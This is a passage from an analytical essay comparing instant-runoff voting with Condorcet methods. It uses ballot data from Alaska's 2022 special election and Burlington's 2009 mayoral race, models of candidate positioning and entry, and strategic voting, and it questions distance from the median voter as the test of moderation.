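Alaska's special election had three main candidates: Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. Foley and Maskin describe Palin as a Trumpist and Begich as less extreme. They give these shares of the ballots, which they have rounded:

| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Nobody second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
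| Peltola | 25.5% | 2.5% | – | 13% | 41% |
| Palin | 18% | – | 2% | 11% | 31% |
| Begich | – | 14% | 8% | 6% | 28% |

Begich had the fewest first-place votes, so IRV eliminated him. Half of his supporters' ballots went to Palin and more than a quarter to Peltola, who won the final round by 49 to 45.

Begich would have beaten either Peltola or Palin head to head. Against Peltola, he would have had 46%, made up of his own 28% and the 18% who ranked Palin first and him second. Peltola would have had 43%, made up of her own 41% and 2% from Palin's supporters. Against Palin, Begich would have won 53.5% to 33.5%. Palin was a spoiler because Begich would have won without her in the race.

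The ballots suggest that Begich was the centrist. If the candidates and voters are on a line, no voter should rank the middle candidate last. Only 4.5% of voters ranked both of the others above Begich, while 33.5% ranked both of the others above Palin and 32% above Peltola. With Peltola's supporters at one end of the line and Palin's at the other, Peltola's make up the first 41% of voters and Begich's the next 28%, so the median voter was a Begich supporter. Real ballots are unlikely to provide a much clearer example of a center squeeze.

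However, IRV did not elect the candidate farthest from the median. Peltola beat Palin head-to-head, so if voters ranked candidates by distance, she was closer to the median than Palin. Graham-Squire and McCune describe Peltola as "a moderate, non-polarizing candidate". Plurality would also have elected her.

### How secure was Begich's lead?

Begich's position as Condorcet winner depended on how many of Palin's supporters ranked him second. The exact ballot counts in Graham-Squire and McCune give him 87,888 votes to Peltola's 79,458, a lead of 8,430. (They print 93,052 for Begich, but that adds his 34,078 second places from Palin's supporters to Palin's first-place total instead of his own.)

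If 8,431 of the 34,078 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second, about a quarter, had ranked only Palin, Peltola would have beaten Begich by one vote. Since she also beat Palin, she would have been the Condorcet winner. The share of Palin's supporters who ranked only her would have risen from 36% to 50%.

In that case, IRV would still have elected Peltola, and the election would have counted as one in which the rules agree, even though voters' opinions of the candidates were the same. Some of the recorded agreements may therefore be center squeezes that short ballots conceal, so the 1.1% failure rate could understate how often IRV fails to elect the candidate whom most voters prefer to each rival.

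The 21,237 people who ranked only Palin number more than twice Begich's lead over Peltola, but they could have reversed it only if about 70% of them preferred Peltola. Among Palin's supporters who ranked a second candidate, 90% chose Begich. If the others had divided the same way, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 57% to 43%. The ballots that ranked only Palin probably made his lead look smaller than it was.

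The same three candidates ran again in November 2022, in the regular election for the seat. A fourth candidate won less than 2% of the vote. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner, and IRV elected her. Graham-Squire and McCune think higher turnout in the general election is the most likely reason for her gains. Unless the candidates had changed their positions in three months, either the median voter was closer to Peltola in November or voters were judging the candidates on something other than ideology. The Condorcet winner of a single election is therefore a less reliable sign of which candidate is moderate than the August ballots alone might suggest.

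### Burlington, 2009

In Burlington's mayoral election, the last three candidates were the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss, the Democrat Andy Montroll and the Republican Kurt Wright. After the other two candidates were eliminated, Wright had 3,297 votes, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. IRV then eliminated Montroll, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668, as FairVote's *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems* acknowledges. A Condorcet method would therefore have elected Montroll, and plurality would have elected Wright.

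Montroll was in the middle by party label, and the ballots mostly support that placement. Of the voters who ranked all three candidates, 13% put Montroll last, compared with 35% for Kiss and 52% for Wright. The equivalent figure for Begich in Alaska was 6%, so a left–right line fits Burlington less well than Alaska, but no other order of the candidates fits Burlington better. With Kiss's supporters on the left and Wright's on the right, the median voter was a Montroll supporter.

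Montroll, a Democrat, was a centrist by the standards of Burlington, where a Progressive held the mayor's office and a Green was also running. In a more conservative city, he might have been well to the left of the median voter. As in Alaska, his lead over Kiss depended on a rival's supporters. If 591 of the 1,513 voters who ranked Wright first and Montroll second had ranked only Wright, Kiss would have been the Condorcet winner.

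Burlington repealed IRV after this election. Graham-Squire and McCune accept that even a single failure can have large consequences, and point out that Maine uses IRV to allocate its presidential electors.

### What rare disagreement means for the gap

Only elections where the rules pick different winners contribute to the average moderation gap, so we can use real ballots to put an upper limit on the gap without knowing any candidate's ideology.

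Take the American failure rate of 1.1%, and suppose that when IRV misses, its winner is farther from the median voter by 0.10 on a line of length 1, roughly as in the state simulations. The average gap is then

$$\frac{2}{181} \times 0.10 \approx 0.001,$$

compared with 0.041 in the simulations with ideal voters and four candidates. Even if IRV's winner had been farther out by half the length of the line in both Burlington and Alaska, the average gap would be only 0.0055. If the true failure rate were 4%, an extra distance of 0.10 would give a gap of 0.004, which is still only a tenth of the simulated one.

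On the ballots we have, a Condorcet method would have elected winners who were hardly more moderate on average. But the choice of rule mattered in the few elections where the winner would have been different. In Alaska, it determined which party held the state's only House seat for the months until November.

### What the ballots leave out

This calculation holds the candidates fixed. The candidates in these elections chose to run under IRV, and many had begun their careers under plurality. Foley and Maskin object that surveys like Stephanopoulos's miss the races in which centrists stayed out because they expected to lose. If a different rule brought more centrists into the race, a recount of old ballots would not show it. This is the most serious limit on the evidence, because differences in who runs are also the most likely reason that real elections disagree with the simulations.

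Recounts can also use only the rankings that voters supplied. In 95 of the 182 elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied, the winner finished with less than half of all the votes cast, because so many ballots had dropped out of the count. In 72 of the elections, voters couldn't rank every candidate because the ballot didn't have room. In the final round of the 2010 election for San Francisco's District 10 supervisor, the winner had only 24.3% of all the votes cast and the runner-up had less, so more than half of the voters had ranked neither finalist. A head-to-head result in such an election is weak evidence of which finalist most voters preferred.

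People might also fill in their ballots differently under a Condorcet method, and there is almost no experience to show whether they would. Marquette, Michigan, used one such method, Nanson's, for city elections in the 1920s, although Hill writes that no public election has ever used a Condorcet method. Nanson's method repeatedly eliminates the candidates with below-average Borda scores, so it never eliminates a Condorcet winner, whose score is always above average. Foley and Maskin say such elections are rare partly because comparing every pair of candidates was laborious before computers.

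Ballots don't measure ideology. They can suggest that Begich stood between Peltola and Palin, but not how far he was from either. Local elections are often nonpartisan, and voters may choose based on competence, neighbourhood or personal acquaintance, so the Condorcet winner may not be a moderate. The left–right line describes partisan contests better. Foley and Maskin report that in 100 state and federal elections in Maine and Alaska with at least three candidates, the ballots were close enough to single-peaked that every election had a Condorcet winner.

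To find out whether IRV's winners are more extreme, we need a measure of ideology that doesn't come from the ballots, such as surveys of the candidates or their votes in office. If researchers instead estimated the candidates' positions from the rankings by assuming that voters rank candidates by distance along a line, Black's theorem would put the Condorcet winner nearest the median voter by construction, so we couldn't use those estimates to test the claim.

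### The ideology of actual winners

A study of Alaska's reform, whose abstract appears in Ballotpedia's *Academic studies on ranked choice voting (RCV)*, surveyed candidates' ideological and policy positions, compared individual rematches before and after the reform, and examined coalitions in the legislature. It found that more extremists ran after the reform, but the winners were more likely than before to be centrists willing to work with the other party.

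This is encouraging for IRV's supporters, but it compares Alaska's new system with the old one, which used closed party primaries followed by a plurality general election. Alaska replaced both parts at once. Its new primary is open to all voters and sends four candidates to the general election, so moderates who would have lost a closed primary can now reach the November ballot. That could have produced more centrist winners even if the general election had still used plurality. A before-and-after comparison in one state can't separate the effects of the two changes, or rule out that politics in Alaska was shifting for other reasons.

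The study also doesn't compare IRV with a Condorcet method, but the ballots allow a rough comparison. Graham-Squire and McCune's database includes 13 Alaskan elections from 2022, and the IRV winner was also the Condorcet winner in 12 of them. With the same candidates and ballots, a Condorcet method would have changed only the result of the August House race, electing a Republican instead of a Democrat.

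## Would candidates and voters act differently under each rule?

The simulations and the recounts both leave out how candidates and voters would respond to a change of rule. A centrist whom IRV would eliminate might move towards one of her rivals and win, in which case models with fixed candidates overstate the gap between the rules. If she instead decided not to run, the rules would agree on the ballots for the two remaining partisans, and recounts would understate the gap. Voters could also adapt, because a Condorcet method, unlike IRV, gives partisans a reason to rank a centrist last.

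### A centrist who chooses her position

In their manuscript on polarisation, Atkinson and Ganz let the centrist M see where L and R stand before choosing any position between them. She wants to be as close to the median as she can while still winning. In their example, voters are evenly spread from −1 to 1, L stands at −0.4 and R at 0.5. M gets 22.5% of first-place votes wherever she stands between them. L always gets at least 30% and R at least 25%, so IRV always eliminates M first.

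The manuscript doesn't consider positions outside the two rivals, but one of those would work:

| M's position | M | L | R | IRV winner | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% | 40% | 37.5% | L | M |
| 0.3 | 22.5% | 47.5% | 30% | L | M |
| −0.45 | 28.75% | 23.75% | 47.5% | M | L |

At −0.45, M takes the voters to the left of L. IRV eliminates L, and M beats R by 51.25% to 48.75%. So under IRV, a newcomer who only wants to win should stand slightly farther from the median than L. Under a Condorcet method she should stand closer to the median than L, since any position between −0.4 and 0.4 wins.

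If L and R are farther apart, M can win from between them. Let their distances from the median be $l$ and $r$, with R the more distant. M's best plan is to move towards R and take enough of R's voters to survive the first round, which requires

$$\frac{l+r}{4} \ge \frac{1}{2} - \frac{m+r}{4}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \ge 2 - l - 2r.$$

She then meets L in the final round and wins if $m < l$. Both conditions can hold only if $l + r > 1$, so her rivals must be more than half the length of the line apart. (The manuscript's formula requires only that M outlast R. With L at −0.4 and R at 0.55, she could do that from 0.5, but L would then beat her.)

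Suppose L is at −0.5 and R is at 0.6. If M stands at the median, she finishes last and L wins. If she moves to 0.3, she ties with R in the first round, survives because the manuscript's tie-breaking rule favours her, and beats L by 55 to 45. The winner is then 0.3 from the median instead of 0.5.

To measure the average effect, we can again draw L and R at random from the two halves of the evenly spread electorate. If M stays at the median, she wins a third of elections, and the winner is on average 0.148 from the median. If she can choose any position between her rivals, she wins half of them, and the average distance falls to 0.111. A Condorcet method would always elect M at the median, so strategic positioning removes exactly a quarter of the gap between the two rules in this model.

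Polarisation makes M's task harder. Atkinson and Ganz prove that if all the voters and both partisans move outward, the most moderate position from which M can win moves outward too. In the last example, if everyone except M moves out by 0.1, L is at −0.6 and R at 0.7. To win, M must then stand at 0.5 instead of 0.3, which is twice as far as the voters moved. With nobody left near the median, she ties with L in the final round, and a median voter at 0 decides in her favour.

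### The threat of a new candidate

A centrist may influence an election without running in it. In *Robust Electoral Competition*, Atkinson and Ganz compare a two-party system to a town with two pizza shops. Competition keeps prices down, but if one shop raises its prices, the other can follow, and only a third shop could bring them back down. Similarly, two parties that both want to win should converge on the median voter. But if one nominates somebody far to the right, the other can move left and still win, as long as it stays slightly closer to the median than its rival.

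A third candidate in the centre would correct this if she could win. In Atkinson and Ganz's earlier example of a polarised electorate, IRV eliminates the centrist, even though she would beat the left candidate by 65 to 35 and the right candidate by 60 to 40. The parties can therefore safely ignore her. Under a Condorcet method she would win, so the parties have to nominate candidates close enough to the median to keep her out. Atkinson and Ganz argue that this threat works even if no third candidate runs.

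They don't calculate how far apart the parties could stand, but for evenly spread voters the sums are short. Put the two parties at equal distances from the median, and let a newcomer choose any position between them:

| Rule | Greatest distance at which the parties are safe | Where they stand among the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.67 | 17th and 83rd percentiles |
| IRV | 0.50 | 25th and 75th percentiles |
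| Condorcet method | 0 | 50th percentile |

IRV thus puts more pressure on the parties than plurality does, but it leaves them a wide range of safe positions. It can even discourage a party from moving toward the median. If L moves from −0.5 to −0.4 while R stays at 0.5, L beats R in a two-candidate race, but a newcomer just outside L at −0.45 can then win, as in the first table. This can't happen under a Condorcet method, because L would win head to head against any newcomer farther from the median.

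Convergence is also possible under IRV. Suppose three candidates all stand at the median and one of them moves slightly to the right. That candidate gets almost 50% of first-place votes, while the other two share the rest. Plurality elects the one who moved. IRV eliminates one of the two still at the median, and the other wins with just over half the votes. Leaving the median therefore helps a candidate under plurality, but not under IRV or a Condorcet method. Buisseret and Prato (2022), in *Politics Transformed?*, summarise a 2005 paper by Steven Callander that finds both kinds of outcome under IRV, some with every candidate at the median and others with two polarised candidates, so we can't predict from theory alone which one to expect.

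Simulations in which candidates adjust their positions before the vote suggest that IRV produces more polarised outcomes. In one set, voters' positions follow a bell curve and five candidates start at random positions. Each candidate then moves to improve its chance of winning, but is penalised for straying from its starting point. Under minimax, the candidates gather near the median. Under IRV they avoid it, because rivals on both sides can take enough first-choice votes to eliminate anyone who stands there, and few winners come from the centre. The minimax winner was closer to the average voter than the IRV winner in 998 of 1,000 elections.

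That figure is striking, but it counts only how often the minimax winner was closer, not by how much. The simulations also discard any starting field without candidates on both sides of the centre, which makes a squeeze more likely, and they assume that candidates can estimate their chances well. Still, they suggest another way to interpret the 99% agreement on real ballots. If centrists move away or drop out before the election, IRV has no Condorcet winner near the median to eliminate, so recounting the ballots under a Condorcet method would not reveal the effect.

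### Candidates who stay out

Foley and Maskin give examples of centrists who stayed out. Rob Portman, a traditional Republican senator from Ohio, retired in 2022 and would probably have lost his party's primary to a candidate backed by Donald Trump. JD Vance won the nomination and then beat the Democrat, Tim Ryan. Foley and Maskin guess how Ohioans would have ranked the three:

| Share of voters | 38% | 7% | 9% | 46% |
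|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ryan | Portman | Portman | Vance |
| Second | Portman | Ryan | Vance | Portman |
| Third | Vance | Vance | Ryan | Ryan |

Portman has 16% of first-place votes, so IRV eliminates him and Vance beats Ryan by 55 to 45. Portman would beat Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 62 to 38 (Foley and Maskin print 60 to 40 for Portman against Ryan). Foley and Maskin also mention Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, senators who did not seek re-election in 2024.

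These cases make it plausible that recounts miss some centrists, but they are weak evidence about IRV because the rankings are invented and the real elections used party primaries and plurality. To show that IRV keeps centrists out, researchers would need to find centrists declining to run where IRV was already in use.

*Policy Polarization and Strategic Candidacy in Elections under the Alternative Vote Rule* (Dellis, Gauthier-Belzile and Oak, 2015) formally models who runs under the alternative vote, another name for IRV. Potential candidates have fixed positions at the median and at equal distances to its left and right. Each decides whether running is worth the cost, given who else is likely to run. They care about the winner's policies, not about holding office. Voters rank everyone sincerely.

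In this model, under both plurality and IRV, either one candidate runs unopposed or a candidate from the left faces one from the right. The second outcome is stable only if a centrist would gain too little by entering. To win under plurality, she needs more first-place votes than either opponent, but under IRV she needs only to avoid last place, since she would win the final round. If the first-place shares would be 40% for the left, 32% for the centrist and 28% for the right, she wins under IRV but not under plurality. IRV therefore never allows more polarisation than plurality, and sometimes allows less.

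In a symmetric electorate, though, Dellis and colleagues find that IRV and plurality support the same amount of polarization. The left and right candidates get equal shares of first-choice votes, so a centrist who outpolls one of them outpolls both. This result depends on the only potential centrist being exactly at the median. Suppose voters are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with candidates L at −0.6 and R at 0.6. A centrist at 0 gets 30% of first-choice votes to their 35% each and loses under both rules. At 0.3 she still gets 30%, but R drops to 27.5%, so IRV eliminates R and elects her, while plurality elects L.

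The model doesn't include a Condorcet method, but one is easy to add. The centrist then wins whenever she runs. Let $y$ be each partisan's distance from the median, and suppose that every citizen's loss equals their distance from the winner. If L and R both run, each wins half the time, so L's average loss is $y$. If L drops out, R wins and L's loss is $2y$, so running reduces L's average loss by $y$. The centrist loses $y$ if she stays out and nothing if she runs, so running reduces her loss by $y$ too. If the cost of running is low enough for the partisans to run, it is also low enough for her, so L and R running without her is not an equilibrium.

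If candidates' losses grow faster than the distance between their positions and the winner's, the partisans have more at stake than the centrist. A polarised pair can then survive under a Condorcet method, but only if the cost of running is high enough to deter the centrist and too low to deter the partisans. This matters in practice because campaigning is expensive, and a potential centrist without a party's money, staff or loyal voters is not much of a threat under any voting rule.

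Once a centrist has entered under a Condorcet method, nobody else in the model has a reason to run, so she is unopposed. A median candidate can also run unopposed under plurality and IRV, but those rules allow polarised contests over a wider range of positions. If Condorcet methods did what their supporters hope, voters might therefore face two nearly identical candidates or only one. Atkinson and Ganz acknowledge that some people would dislike having indistinguishable candidates, and write that a truly competitive election needs no more than two. But the threat of a challenger constrains a lone candidate only on policy positions that voters can compare. If she is lazy or incompetent, somebody with almost the same position has to be willing to run against her.

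*Running Towards Rankings* (Colner 2025) found that when American cities adopt IRV, the number of candidates rises temporarily, and most of the added candidates have little chance of winning. This is roughly what one would expect if IRV changed the prospects of serious contenders only slightly. The study doesn't show whether the new candidates were moderates, and no similar study of Condorcet methods is possible until somebody uses them.

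### Does seeking second preferences moderate candidates?

FairVote and other supporters of IRV expect it to change how candidates campaign. Donald Horowitz, a scholar of ethnic conflict, made a similar argument earlier about ethnically divided countries. He argued that a candidate who needs a majority must often attract lower rankings from voters in other groups, and will avoid extreme positions to get them. Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman replied with models in the tradition of Anthony Downs, in which parties choose positions to win votes, and concluded that IRV doesn't always reduce polarisation. Horowitz answered them in 2004. Atsusaka and Landsman (2025), in *When Does Ranked-Choice Voting Reduce Polarization?*, describe these as two competing camps and find "little scholarly consensus" on the evidence.

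The mechanism can fail. Suppose that 60% of voters belong to one group, with 35% supporting its hardline candidate and 25% its moderate. The other 40% belong to a second group and support its only candidate, but rank the first group's moderate second. IRV eliminates the moderate. If all of the moderate's supporters rank the hardliner next, the hardliner wins by 60 to 40 with no votes from the second group.

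Under instant-runoff voting, the second group's lower rankings never count, because its candidate reaches the final round. A serious contender therefore gains most by appealing to supporters of candidates likely to be eliminated early, and those supporters may be moderates or extremists. Under a Condorcet method, the moderate in this example beats the hardliner by 65 to 35 and the second group's candidate by 60 to 40. Horowitz's argument about lower rankings therefore applies at least as well to Condorcet methods, which count them on every ballot.

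Buisseret and Prato identify a different problem. In their model, candidate C has a large bloc of loyal supporters who rank nobody else. A majority prefers both A and B to C but is divided between them. A has more core supporters than B, and the rest of the majority are moderates who could support either. A and B each choose whether to appeal to their core supporters or to the moderates. Voters rank only the candidates they like enough, and don't vote if there are none.

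Under plurality, A and B both need more first-place votes to beat C, so each appeals to the larger of two groups, moderates or their own core supporters. Under IRV, A only needs enough first-place votes to finish ahead of B, and can then beat C with the second preferences of B's supporters.

This example follows their formulas. Of 1,000 voters who prefer A or B to C, 450 are A's core supporters, 80 are B's and 470 are moderates. C has 530 votes from other voters. B appeals to the moderates, who lean very slightly towards B. If A also appeals to the moderates, 62% of A's core supporters vote, compared with 66% if A appeals to those core supporters instead.

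| | A appeals to moderates | A appeals to core supporters |
|---|---|---|
| First-place votes for A | 279 | 297 |
| First-place votes for B | 285 | 285 |
| IRV eliminates | A | B |
| Final round | C beats B, 530 to 420 | A beats C, 534 to 530 |

IRV makes A's campaign less moderate. A does better by abandoning the moderates, because enough of them still rank A second. Under plurality, A would appeal to the moderates, because they outnumber A's core supporters.

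In the model, B has at least as much reason to moderate under IRV as under plurality, and so does A if B's core support is large enough. IRV can make A less moderate when A has many more core supporters than B, when people feel strongly about their own candidate, and when few people are keen to vote. Buisseret and Prato observe that reformers consider IRV most necessary under these conditions. They add in a later abstract, *Electoral Competition, Turnout, and Ranked Choice Voting* (2023), that IRV may also increase the chance of electing a candidate who would lose every two-candidate contest.

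Neither version compares IRV with a Condorcet method, and the example isn't a reason to prefer a Condorcet method. C's supporters rank nobody else, so A beats B head to head exactly when A has more first-place votes than B. A's final round against C is also their head-to-head contest. So as long as C isn't last in first-place votes, A wins under IRV exactly when A is the Condorcet winner on the ballots. A Condorcet method would give A much the same reason to appeal to core supporters, and could differ from IRV only if there were a cycle.

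IRV seems to change campaigns modestly. *Impact of Cross-Endorsements in Ranked Choice Voting Elections* (Hutchinson and Fitzgerald, 2025) found cross-endorsements, in which two candidates ask their supporters to rank the other second, in 29 of 440 American contests since 2010, or about 7%. FairVote published the count and has no reason to understate it. For *How to Run a Campaign Under Ranked Choice Voting* (2026), Sightline interviewed campaign staff in Alaska and in Portland, Oregon, who described some new elements but said that the daily work of a campaign was not much different. The article also suggests that Mary Peltola's friendly style probably helped her win support from people who weren't Democrats. Friendliness may well attract lower rankings from other candidates' supporters, but it doesn't require a change of policy.

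### Ranking the centrist last

Under a Condorcet method, but not under IRV, partisans may be able to help their favourite by burying a centrist, which means insincerely ranking her last. If the centrist would beat their favourite head to head, burying her can't change that contest, because the partisans already rank their favourite first. But it can make her lose to another candidate. This can create a cycle, and the tie-breaking rule may then elect their favourite.

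Foley and Maskin illustrate this with Alaska's August 2022 election, in which Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner. About 25.5% of voters ranked Peltola first, Begich second and Sarah Palin last. If 12% of the electorate, nearly half of this group, had instead ranked Palin second and Begich last, Palin would have beaten Begich by 45.5% to 41.5%. Begich would still have beaten Peltola, and Peltola would still have beaten Palin, creating a cycle. Black's method, which resolves cycles with Borda points, would have elected Peltola.

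It would have been a very delicate operation. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, and the points for unranked places shared, the sincere totals per hundred voters are 211.5 for Begich, 200.5 for Peltola and 188 for Palin. Each 1% of the electorate that buries Begich moves one point from him to Palin. The results under Black's method are therefore:

| Share of all voters who bury Begich | Winner |
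|---|---|
| Less than 11% | Begich |
| 11% to 12.5% | Peltola |
| More than 12.5% | Palin |

Peltola's supporters would have had to coordinate to within 1.5% of the electorate, and opinion polls are not precise enough for that. If too many had taken part, the candidate they liked least would have won.

Minimax is much easier to exploit. Once more than 12.5% of voters bury Begich, his defeat by Palin is larger than Peltola's defeat by Begich, whether measured by margin or by votes against the loser. Minimax then elects Peltola, however many more voters bury Begich, because Palin's loss to Peltola is always larger than Peltola's loss to Begich. The choice of tie-breaker, which barely matters when voters are sincere, could therefore matter a great deal if they were strategic.

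Foley and Maskin respond to burying with a tie-breaking rule from Maskin and Robinette (2025) that is designed to resist it. The rule gives each candidate a diversity score, which is the number of different rankings that put the candidate first, counting only rankings that at least 5% of voters submit. A centrist's supporters divide over which side to rank second, while a partisan's supporters mostly agree, so the centrist tends to have the highest score. If there is a cycle, the rule drops the candidate with the lowest score. If candidates tie for the lowest score, it drops whichever of them has the fewest first-place votes.

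On the sincere Alaskan ballots, Begich scores 3 and the others score 2 each. If Peltola's supporters bury Begich, they create a new ranking with Peltola first, which raises her score to 3. Palin now has the lowest score, so the rule drops her, and Begich still beats Peltola by 46 to 43.

However, the protection was narrower than it looks. One of the three rankings that counted for Begich came from the 6% of voters who ranked only him. If slightly more than 1% of all voters had switched from that ranking to one of the other two, it would have fallen below the 5% cut-off, leaving Begich and Palin tied with two rankings each. Begich had fewer first-place votes than Palin, so he would have been eliminated and Peltola would have won. Foley and Maskin say they chose the cut-off using data from Maine and Alaska, so other places might need a different one. Voters would also have to accept a rather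 unfamiliar way of deciding an election.

Bullet voting is less effective than burying for the party that uses it. When one of Peltola's supporters leaves Begich off the ballot, Begich loses a vote against Palin, but Palin doesn't gain one. Creating a cycle this way would have taken 78% of Peltola's supporters who ranked Begich second, compared with 39% if they had buried him.

The greater danger for a centrist is bullet voting by the weaker party. In Foley and Maskin's example with Red, Purple and Blue, Red becomes the Condorcet winner if enough of Blue's supporters omit the centrist, Purple. There is then no cycle, so a tie-breaking rule cannot help Purple. Blue's supporters have good reason to rank Purple, whom they prefer to Red. But many Americans already cast bullet votes under IRV with little to gain from it, and a campaign that tells its supporters to rank only Blue could make Red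 the winner.

Under IRV, by contrast, strategic voting tends to help centrists. In Alaska, Palin's supporters would have got a better result by ranking Begich first. Foley and Maskin calculate that Begich would have won if 3% of the electorate, all of whom ranked Palin first and Begich second, had ranked Begich first instead. On their rounded figures, anything over 1.5% would have been enough, because Palin would then have finished last. These voters needed to know only that Palin would probably lose to Peltola and Begich probably would not. Insincere voting could therefore narrow the gap between the two rules, by helping centrists under IRV and hurting them under a Condorcet method. Simulations that assume sincere voting include neither effect.

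### Would real Condorcet elections disappoint?

The most sustained case that they would comes from Parsons and Hutchinson (2025), in *Reform for Realists*. They object to comparing the actual record of a reform that people have used with the hypothetical performance of one that they haven't, especially when the prediction depends on how rational voters and candidates "should" behave. Under real conditions, they argue, a Condorcet method might even elect the candidate whom most voters oppose. (Hutchinson also co-wrote FairVote's study of cross-endorsements.)

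Short ballots alone could produce such a result, as in the earlier example, where they make L the Condorcet winner although 60% of voters prefer M to L. IRV, however, elects L in that example whether or not voters submit short ballots. This possibility weakens the claim that a Condorcet method would do better, but does not show that it would do worse.

Foley and Maskin propose a ballot that might reduce the problem. Voters would choose three finalists in an open primary, then vote on each pair in the general election, for example Ryan or Portman, Ryan or Vance, and Portman or Vance. They hope this would make voters think less about their first choice. Partisans would also face a direct choice between the two candidates other than their favorite, which people can skip on a ranked ballot without noticing. People could still leave a contest blank or vote insincerely, and nobody knows how many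 would.

The complaint about hypothetical behaviour also applies to some arguments against Condorcet methods. Predictions of mass burying assume that voters know all the head-to-head standings and act on them, and there is as little experience of that as of parties converging to keep out a centrist. Foley and Maskin themselves list as open questions how serious strategic voting would be and whether voters would still line up from left to right if the rule changed.

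Both sides want trials of Condorcet methods. Foley and Maskin would begin with states, while Parsons and Hutchinson would begin with private organisations and then move to cities. Parsons and Hutchinson see no case for using the methods in government elections now, particularly at state or federal level. City elections would show how many voters rank a centrist when the rule uses those rankings, and whether campaigns tell voters not to. They would show less about whether centrists enter partisan races, since many city elections are nonpartisan and the candidates who stayed out in Foley and Maskin's examples were senators.

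## Is closeness to the median voter the right test?

The comparisons between IRV and Condorcet methods have mostly scored winners by their distance from the median voter. Two very different winners can get the same score, and not everyone agrees that the candidate closest to the median should win.

### What an average distance leaves out

McCune and colleagues found IRV winners slightly closer to the median in the four-candidate Michigan simulations. The rules disagree about 35% of the time in these simulations, and the winners' average distances from the median differ by 0.006. When the rules disagree, the IRV winner is closer by only about 0.017 on average (0.006/0.35).

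Two winners can be about equally far from the median voter and still be far from each other. If IRV elects somebody 0.10 to the left of the median and a Condorcet method elects somebody 0.12 to the right, their distances from the median differ by 0.02, but the winners are 0.22 apart.

The same thing happens with three random candidates and evenly spread voters. When the rules disagree, the IRV winner is on average 0.083 farther from the median than the Condorcet winner. Integrating over the same elections gives an average distance of 0.137 between the two winners, which is larger because they are on opposite sides of the median voter in three out of seven of these elections.

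Percentages can mislead in a different way. Here are two invented states with evenly spread voters:

| | Condorcet winner's average distance | IRV winner's average distance | Gap | Vote for a candidate at the IRV distance against one at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 (100%) | 49% |
| Second state | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 (30%) | 37% |

IRV winners are "100% more extreme" in the first state, but a typical one would almost tie with a candidate at the exact median. The problem is much bigger in the second state, even though the percentage is smaller.

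An average also treats many small departures from the median like a few large ones. Suppose one rule always elects a winner 0.12 from the median, while another elects a winner 0.08 away nine times out of ten and 0.45 away the tenth time. The second rule has the lower average, 0.117, but one in ten of its winners is close to the end of the line. Anyone who mainly wants to keep extremists out of office should prefer the first rule, which also has the lower average squared distance, 0.014 compared with 0.026.

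The Michigan simulations are a mild example of this, since IRV has the lower average distance but gives candidates on the far right a slightly better chance of winning.

### Distances made from survey answers

The distances in the state simulations also depend on how the researchers turned survey answers into positions. McCune and colleagues gave each of the seven ideology answers an equal 0.143 of the line, so their headline gap of 0.041 is less than a third of the width of one answer.

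The survey gives the order of the answers but not the distances between them. Suppose the median voter is in the middle of the "middle of the road" segment, the Condorcet winner is in the middle of "somewhat conservative" and the IRV winner is in the middle of "conservative". With equal segments, the IRV winner is 100% farther from the median. If the second step is really half as long as the first, the figure is 50%, and if it is twice as long, the figure is 200%. (Changing the lengths could also change how voters rank the candidates, and so who wins.)

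We could avoid the problem by measuring the share of voters between the winner and the median, which requires knowing only their order. But for a winner 0.1 from the centre, that share is 18% in the tent-shaped electorate from the earlier table of exclusion zones, 10% if voters are evenly spread, and 6% in the shallow V. The same winner looks most moderate in the most polarised electorate because fewer voters are near the centre. Neither measure is clearly right, so a small gap on either is weak evidence about how differently two winners would govern.

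### The case for the median candidate

Foley and Maskin appeal to two principles that bear on moderation: the will of the majority should prevail, and a happy medium is better than either of two warring extremes. In *Bracket Voting*, Foley (2026) calls it undemocratic to elect anyone other than the Condorcet winner when there is one, because a majority would have preferred the Condorcet winner to the person elected. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) makes the related argument that any other choice is unstable, because a coordinated majority could overthrow it.

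When voters rank candidates by distance along a line, majority rule and closeness to the median voter favour the same candidate. They can conflict when voters care about something else. If most voters think the centrist is corrupt and prefer a competent partisan, a Condorcet method that elected the partisan would follow majority rule but score worse on moderation. Majority rule therefore supports electing the Condorcet winner, but it supports electing the candidate closest to the median voter only to the extent that the spatial model is accurate.

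In *The Myth of the Condorcet Winner*, Edelman rejects the view that the Condorcet winner is the best choice, which he says legal scholars broadly share. His objections are both normative and factual.

### Should a moderate always win?

FairVote objects that a Condorcet winner may be disliked less than the other candidates without being liked. In its example, a strong liberal and a strong conservative each have 40% to 50% of the vote, and a moderate has 10% to 15%. The moderate is everyone else's second choice, so the moderate wins under a Condorcet method unless one of the others has a majority. FairVote suggests that the 80% to 90% of voters who lean clearly to one side might prefer their own candidate to have some chance of winning.

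Whether partisan voters prefer a moderate winner depends on how they feel about the other side's candidate. In a simple example, the liberal is at −0.3, the moderate at 0 and the conservative at 0.3, and without a Condorcet method the liberal and the conservative each win half the time. A voter at −0.3 is 0.3 from the moderate. A partisan winner is equally likely to be at distance 0 or 0.6 from that voter, which also averages 0.3. If voters' dissatisfaction is proportional to distance, this voter is indifferent, and everyone between the two partisans prefers the moderate. FairVote's argument works for voters who think a moderate is nearly as bad as the opposing partisan, but voters who especially fear the opposing partisan would prefer the moderate.

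The 80% to 90% also consist of two groups who want opposite things. If more than half the electorate leaned left, the median voter would be on the left, and a Condorcet method could elect a left-wing candidate.

FairVote's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a country sometimes wants a leader who will move the centre, as Franklin Roosevelt and Ronald Reagan did. In a model with fixed voters, no candidate can change voters' minds, so such a leader counts as merely extreme. However, IRV doesn't select for the ability to persuade voters, and it may elect a candidate far from the median who persuades nobody.

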